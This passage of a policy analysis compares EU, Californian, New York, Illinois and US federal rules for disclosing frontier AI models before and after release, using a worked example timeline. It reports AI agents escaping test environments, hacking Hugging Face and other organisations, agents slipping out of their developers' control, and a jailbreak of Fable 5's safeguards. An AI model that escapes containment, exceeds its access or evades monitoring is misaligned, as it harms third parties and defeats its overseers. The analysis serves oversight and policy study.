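The Code is much vaguer about what the board must be told. Commitment 8 requires someone to provide "assurance" to the supervisory part of the company's management body, or to another suitable independent body, that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. The Code suggests that a board committee oversee these methods, that an executive who isn't responsible for research or products monitor them, and that a head of internal audit or someone similar report on whether they work. Management must also check whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

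All of this concerns the company's methods. Commitment 8 doesn't require anyone to give the board the Model Report, the results for a particular model or notice of a launch date. A board might see the Model Report because company rules require the board's approval, but the Code leaves those rules to the company. A signatory could give its board an annual review of risk management and still launch a model without telling the board, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2022.

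The EU rules do somewhat more to protect staff who raise concerns than to inform the board. The Code has provisions on dissent and retaliation, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also set up a whistleblower tool. An engineer who thinks the tests were rushed can therefore tell the AI Office, but the company has no duty to include that objection in the Model Report.

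### The example release under the Code

Suppose the developer in the example release has signed the Code but has no framework yet. Suppose also that on day −100 it fixes its compute budget and sees that training will exceed 10^25 operations. The latest permitted dates depend partly on whether the partner preview includes a customer in the EU. The table counts five business days as a week.

| What the AI Office receives | If an EU partner joins the preview | If the public release is the first EU offer |
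|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model will pass the threshold | Day −86 | Day −86 |
| Safety framework | Day −51 | Day −51 |
| Full Model Report | Day 40 | Day 70 |
| Full Model Report, with the permitted delay | Day 61 | Day 91 |

If everything goes to plan, the AI Office learns that a powerful model is coming almost three months before training ends, then receives nothing else about the model until it goes on the market. When the company's staff start using the model on day 5, the Office has a compute figure and a general policy. The Model Report arrives at least 35 days later. It must describe how the company has used the model so far, including to build or supervise other models, but the Office receives this information too late to influence that use.

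A serious incident would change this timeline. If the model broke into another company's network on day 20 and the developer noticed at once, the first report would be due on day 25, more than two weeks before the partner preview. The Code's incident reporting rules apply throughout a model's life, so this report could be the Office's first information about how the model behaves.

These deadlines for a framework and Model Report don't apply to a developer that doesn't sign the Code. It must still submit the notification, and it must show the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements by "alternative adequate means". Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but signatories know in advance what the Commission expects. The AI Office also promised that, during the first year of the rules, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.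 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined.

### What the AI Office can demand

That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its powers to obtain information could do more than fines to close the gaps in the Code's timetable.

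*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand documents and information by a set deadline. If these aren't enough, *Article 92* lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

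A tester with an employee's access could look for abilities that safeguards hide in the public version of a model. A developer would also find it harder to prepare the model for the test questions if it couldn't see them.

The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must have preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law. The developer doesn't need approval to launch, so the Commission has to find a reason to stop it. That would be hard if the main evidence arrived with the Model Report on launch day. To act in time, the Commission would need to have asked for information earlier, learned of an incident, or heard from a whistleblower.

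The Commission would also need enough staff to read the information it received. In a reply to the European Parliament, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Shortly before the enforcement powers began, she announced a call to expand the EU's capacity for evaluating models, which she aimed to have in place by 2027 (Virkkunen, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Until then, the Commission may be unable to test models as fully as the law allows.

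### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the companies. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then impose a fine.

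These questions are about general company practice. The answers could help the Office interpret later Model Reports, but none of the questions is about whether a particular model is ready for release.

In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same topics, so it isn't clear how many separate rounds there have been.

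Both incidents happened during testing, which revived the question of whether the Act applies before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it was a stretch to treat an escape from a test environment as putting a model into service.

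An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this argument, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official thought the Act became enforceable once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. On this view, the Office can investigate after a test goes badly wrong, but it can't intervene beforehand, even if the test looks likely to go wrong.

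### The dispute over Claude Mythos

The European dispute over Claude Mythos began before the Commission had any of these powers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners and announced that the model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model mattered to European officials because it might find such flaws in European banks or power grids. The Commission spent weeks asking for access but could not compel Anthropic to provide it. Virkkunen told Parliament that, from August, companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

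In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to call for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the EU access to its own cyber model. On 1 June Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, but testing did not begin quickly. The US government's action against Anthropic's models that month may have contributed to the delay.

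In September, five months after the original announcement, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The agency had no chance to test either model before its first release, and attackers can start using a public model within a week.

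Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their own models, although The Next Web treats the testing of Mythos as an early example of the oversight the article was designed to create. The Commission's power to demand access is in Article 92. ENISA's access to Mythos came from an agreement Anthropic made in principle two months before that power took effect. The Commission has not said whether Anthropic would have agreed without the pressure, so the case doesn't show how quickly a developer would respond to a legal order.

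The access may also have been narrower than it sounds. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing, and the choice of safeguards could change the results. It is also unclear what would happen if the agency found a serious problem. ENISA could warn the Commission, which would then have to decide whether the Act gave it grounds to intervene.

### Does the Act cover a model that Europe cannot buy?

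The AI Act's rules apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. In its FAQ, the Commission likewise asks for notice of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that offers a model only to American partners could argue that it has no obligations to the AI Office, however powerful the model is. Anthropic could have made this argument for Mythos Preview. Publicly, though, it treated access as a matter for negotiation, and it settled the dispute with ENISA without a ruling on whether the law required it to provide access.

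*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded to the summer's incidents by insisting that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. But the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU, and much of the legal argument depends on that.

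Even a restricted model could fall under the Act in several ways. Access for one European partner might be enough, because the Commission counts first availability in the EU by any route. The developer might use the model internally for work essential to products it sells in Europe. The model might also escape and cause damage in Europe, as in the Commission's comparison with a virus.

The argument under the Code is stronger for Mythos 5. The Code generally treats all versions that together create a systemic risk as one model, including the most advanced and those with few or no safeguards. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5. If Fable 5 was on sale in the EU, its Model Report should also have covered the risks of Mythos 5, even if no European customer could use that version. Mythos Preview had no public counterpart, so the AI Office would have had a weaker claim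 to a report on it during the weeks when European officials most wanted one.

A developer can also postpone the duty by releasing a model elsewhere first. Suppose the developer in the example launches in the United States on day 70 and in Europe on day 130, and does nothing earlier that counts as placing the model on the EU market, such as giving European partners access. The Model Report would be due on day 130. During the 60 days between the two launches, criminals outside the EU could use the model to attack European companies while the AI Office might still have only the notification and the framework.

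## What California and New York require

A model that launches in the United States before Europe comes under state law first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and has two main disclosure requirements. The developer must publish a report about a model by the day it is deployed, and must send a state office confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. Neither document needs approval, and SB 53 gives the state no power to delay a launch.

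*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind California's SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The law requires much more disclosure than checking. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review reports of serious incidents, but unlike the European Commission, it has no power under the law to test a model or demand documents.

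### Who and what the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any company that has trained one, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that would help an overseer apply only to large developers.

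The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Damage from separate incidents is not added together, so a thousand cyberattacks that each did $10 million in damage would not meet the threshold, even though the total would be $10 billion.

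### The public report

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses one extensively in-house. The law mostly leaves the content of these policies to the company, which must then follow them.

For each new frontier model or substantially modified version, the developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of:

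- the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework
- the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps they took to follow the framework

A system card that contains all the required information is enough. But a summary can be short, and the law doesn't require the random samples of test inputs and outputs that the EU's Model Report must include. A large developer could comply by reporting that it tested a model for cyberattack skills and found the risk acceptable, and an official would have no way to check that claim.

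The developer can also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, but doesn't have to send it to the state.

Since a developer can publish the transparency report at launch, state officials may not see it before customers do. They also may not know which version of the developer's framework applied, because a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. In the example release, a developer that dropped a safeguard requirement on day 60 could launch on day 70 and publish the new framework on day 90. The developer might disclose the change in the transparency report, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly require this.

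### Does a partner preview count as deployment?

The report in the example release is due on day 40 if the partner preview counts as deployment, and on day 70 if it doesn't. Under the statute, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. This definition doesn't require a public launch or a minimum number of customers, so a single partner could be enough.

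Access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment. If the partners in the example are banks that use the model to find flaws in their own software, the developer has deployed it and the report is due on day 40, but if they are security firms that the developer has hired to attack the model, the exception applies.

Previews often combine evaluation with ordinary use. A bank may use a model on its own systems and send the developer comments on how well it works, and the developer could call the whole arrangement an evaluation. The legal test is the preview's primary purpose, so the contract and the partners' actual use would both matter. But the developer makes the first judgement, and it doesn't have to tell the state about the preview. An official would probably learn of a wrong decision only from the press, a partner or an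 employee.

### The confidential summary of internal use

SB 53 doesn't count use by a developer's own staff as deployment, so that use doesn't trigger a public report. Instead, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to the Office in writing.

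A fixed reporting schedule has the same weakness under SB 53 as in Charnock and colleagues' proposal. If the developer in the example sent a summary on day 4, the next wouldn't be due until about day 95. SB 53 also lacks their remedy, which is an earlier report when internal use changes significantly.

The law also requires a summary of "any assessment", without specifying what the assessment must examine. The framework must describe how the company handles the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must carry out any thorough assessments it promises there, but if it promises little, it has little to summarise. The Office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't tell how long or detailed the summaries are.

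### Incident reports

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. These reports are confidential too, although the Office or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

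The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, but only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

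In the earlier case, the developer discovers on day 20 that its model has broken into another company's network, and must report this by day 25 under the EU Code. In California the developer might not have to report it, since nobody was hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion. If the model had deceived its developer in the process, the fourth part of the definition might apply, and the report would be due on day 35, five days before the partner preview.

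The reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later (California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The attack had lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions to the models themselves.

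### What staff can report, and what directors hear

SB 53 protects some employees who report risks, which gives overseers a source of information besides the company's own account. According to the full text reproduced by AGORA, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. If the employee sues for retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

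Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed this definition. It may exclude an engineer who trains models and happens to see a worrying test result. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a breach of SB 53, but it may not help if the danger breaks no law.

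Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. They must share the disclosures and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. This is the only provision of SB 53 that guarantees the board any information about safety, and it applies only when an employee reports a concern. The law doesn't require anyone to give directors the transparency report or warn them of a launch.

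A quarter between briefings can also be too long. If the company last briefed its directors on day 2, and a safety researcher complained on day 10 that staff had skipped a test the framework required, the directors might not hear of the complaint until after the public release.

The following table shows the latest dates in the example release, assuming a large developer, quarterly reporting and an incident that meets the statutory definition.

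| Information | Who receives it | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | The public | Day 40 if partners mainly use the model, day 70 if they mainly evaluate it |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services | Between day 5 and about day 95, depending on the reporting cycle |
| Incident discovered on day 20 | Office of Emergency Services | Day 35 |
| Staff complaint made on day 10 | Officers and directors | Up to about three months later |

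### The compute trigger

All the dates in the table assume that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. A model trained with fewer operations can be equally dangerous, but its developer does not have to provide a transparency report, an internal-use summary or an incident report, although the law encourages developers to report incidents with such models.

Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold, so the gap affects real models. Anthropic has published long system cards anyway, but SB 53 doesn't require one for a model below the threshold. The company could publish a shorter card, or none, without breaking the transparency rule.

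The law counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes the developer makes. Suppose the original run takes 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 2 × 10^25. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the developer can release the model without a report. If it later uses another 2 × 10^25 on an update, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and it must file a report on the updated version. A series of small updates can therefore bring a model under the law, perhaps with little change in what it can do.

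This rule probably doesn't bring the models Anthropic was talking about under the law. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company's figures already include reinforcement learning and other later training. Anthropic hasn't said which models fall below the line. Its use of "most" suggests that some exceed it, and a commenter on the same post guessed that the larger Mythos and Fable models do. If so, the law may still cover Anthropic's strongest models while missing many that its customers use every day.

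A related problem is what counts as training. A developer can use a large model to generate training material for a smaller one, which may then learn to do much of what the larger model can do. SB 53 counts the computing power used to train and modify the smaller model, but doesn't mention the computing power used to generate the material.

California can't easily check whether developers are complying. Unlike EU law, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the authorities that a model has passed the threshold, so a missing transparency report may be a breach or may only mean that the model didn't pass the threshold.

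McCandlish has called for changes, saying that reliance on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25, the same as Europe's. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Supporting a rule likely to burden it more than its competitors makes Anthropic somewhat more credible, although it already deals with the lower threshold in Europe.

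Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset a little over three years of progress. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as compute. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss. That measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts.

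Compute still has an advantage over these alternatives because a developer knows its compute budget before training starts but can only forecast the model's abilities. A rule could therefore use compute to decide who must give early notice, and test results to decide which models need a full report. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Any update would then require the legislature to change the law.

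### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators, who passed them in 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to her signing announcement, large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will assess large developers and publish annual reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

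New York's shorter deadline could matter. If the incident in the example qualified in both states and the developer recognised it at once, the report would be due in New York on day 23 and in California on day 35. The New York office may also understand the reports more easily because its job is to assess developers, whereas California's go to an agency that mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. This is a prediction, since the act has not yet taken effect.

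Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to undergo an independent audit every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as modelled on the California and New York bills, but the audit adds a check by someone other than the developer. The audits cover companies' safety practices, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). They are therefore better at catching a company that routinely ignores its own rules than at judging a particular model. If the auditor in the example finished work a month before training ended, the next audit might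 begin long after the public release.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, defends the transparency approach that the three states share. It argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, so the law should start by making companies disclose their practices and keep their safety promises. This approach works best when the promises are clear, but the first complaint under SB 53 was about an unclear promise.

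### Complaints and penalties

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. The maximum fine for one violation would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum to count as large. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

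In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The model had reached that risk level, but the Midas Project argued that OpenAI deployed it without those safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

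OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model also had a high degree of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified this before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because a company only has to choose a plan and be honest about it.

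OpenAI may well have intended this reading all along. But an overseer who had read only the framework would have expected safeguards that the company didn't think it needed, and OpenAI explained its reading when it launched the model. The case also gives other companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law, but no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public.

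In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, about OpenAI's Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hadn't done so. If the claim is right, this case would be simpler than the first, because the public can see whether a document exists without interpreting a company's policy.

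California's largest action so far concerns the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 didn't cover, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Attorney General Bonta still opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. The first page of the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and have no compute threshold.

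Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it responded to his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

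## How governments get access before release

California's law gives officials documents, while the US federal government has tried to get access to the models themselves. Congress has not passed a law entitling the government to see a model before release, so presidents have relied on executive orders, voluntary agreements and, in June 2026, export controls, all of which an administration can set up in weeks and the next president can cancel in a day.

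### The 2023 reporting duty

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president call on private industry for national defence. Companies had to report:

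- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour

The order required ongoing reports but set no deadline before release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months, but it never finalized the rule. On that schedule, officials would have heard about the training run in the example release well before day 0, but they might not have received test results for the finished model until after its public release on day 70.

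President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the revoked order's tasks resemble those in Trump's June 2026 order, but the duty to report did not come back.

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, made voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that its testers would get access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public reporting of the tests. The NIST unit that does this work is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

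### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. The order is almost entirely about cyberattacks. It directs officials to build a classified benchmark to test a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

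This kind of benchmark measures what a model can do, so it could identify a dangerous model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose which partners get the model early.

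People often shorten this to "30 days before release", which suggests a public launch. On that reading, the government's access in the example release would start on day 40, when partners already have the model. The actual wording gives the following dates.

| Day | Event in the example release | What the order provides for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Internal use starts | Nothing, unless the developer asks whether the model is covered |
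| 10 | None | Earliest start of the access period |
| 40 | Partner preview starts | End of the access period; jointly chosen partners get the model |
| 70 | Public release | No further step |

This access comes earlier than the EU's Model Report, which is due on day 40 at the earliest. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government one day of access and still comply with the wording. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, so there would be no date to count from if the developer skipped the partner preview and released the model directly to the public.

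The order provides for access to the model but doesn't ask for test results, a description of the safeguards or a launch date. The Congressional Research Service says participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. It also warns that 30 days may be too short to find some risks, and that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

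Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The government applied export controls to two models ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, nearly eight weeks before the framework was due. Officials therefore had no settled procedure for reviewing them, and some already distrusted the company because of how it had handled Mythos Preview.

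That earlier model went first to 12 partners and then to about 40 more American companies, in consultation with US security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. According to the Washington Post, Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post also reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

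So officials cared about who had the model as well as what it could do. They could not have learned about the 50 extra organisations from test results, however complete.

Anthropic's statements show some of what the US government knew before 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before launch, the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would bypass the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. The company doesn't break down the hours, so the government's share is unclear.

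The evidence that officials knew the launch date is weaker. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic did not mention those notices in either of its two public statements on the affair. If the source is right, the government had notice and early access but learned of the problem from someone else.

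#### Who told the government

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards soon after the launch, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, according to two people familiar with the company who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged Jassy to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

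Amazon has not publicly described these conversations, and the details of the calls come from unnamed people. The source of the finding is not in doubt, because Anthropic has since confirmed that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon's researchers.

Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the jailbreak was not a serious risk and had refused to fix it (Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

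The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

#### What the report showed

In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with its contents. A person familiar with the government's thinking replied that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the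 problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

The dispute was largely about how to interpret the finding. The technique might be good only for a few simple bugs, or those bugs might be the first sign that the safeguards were failing more generally. To tell which, an official would want to know whether weaker models could do the same thing and whether the technique worked on harder tasks. Anthropic said on the phone that day that weaker models could do it, but the company had a great deal to lose from a shutdown. A quick comparison by CAISI, which had no product to sell, would have given officials an independent answer.

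Talks in Washington stalled within a few days. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

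#### What Anthropic agreed to share

The company made four commitments to the US government when the controls ended:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards before broad release, with its own staff on hand to help.
- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
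- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will work with officials and competitors towards a common standard for security and evaluation.

The first commitment covers safeguards, which the order doesn't mention. But it doesn't specify a number of days, and "broad release" might not include a preview for partners. The second commitment would have covered the Amazon report only if Anthropic had considered the report significant, which it didn't.

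Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, a government would know which of those facts to check, though the scale would not establish whether they were right.

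### Was the government right to step in?

The security argument starts from Mythos 5's hacking abilities, which Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for the public. If a user could remove Fable 5's safeguards, anyone with an account might get those abilities. Semafor reports that officials worried particularly about Chinese access, including that China might copy the model by training another on its answers. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached this level, and that any that did would have to go through the government first so it could strengthen its own defences.

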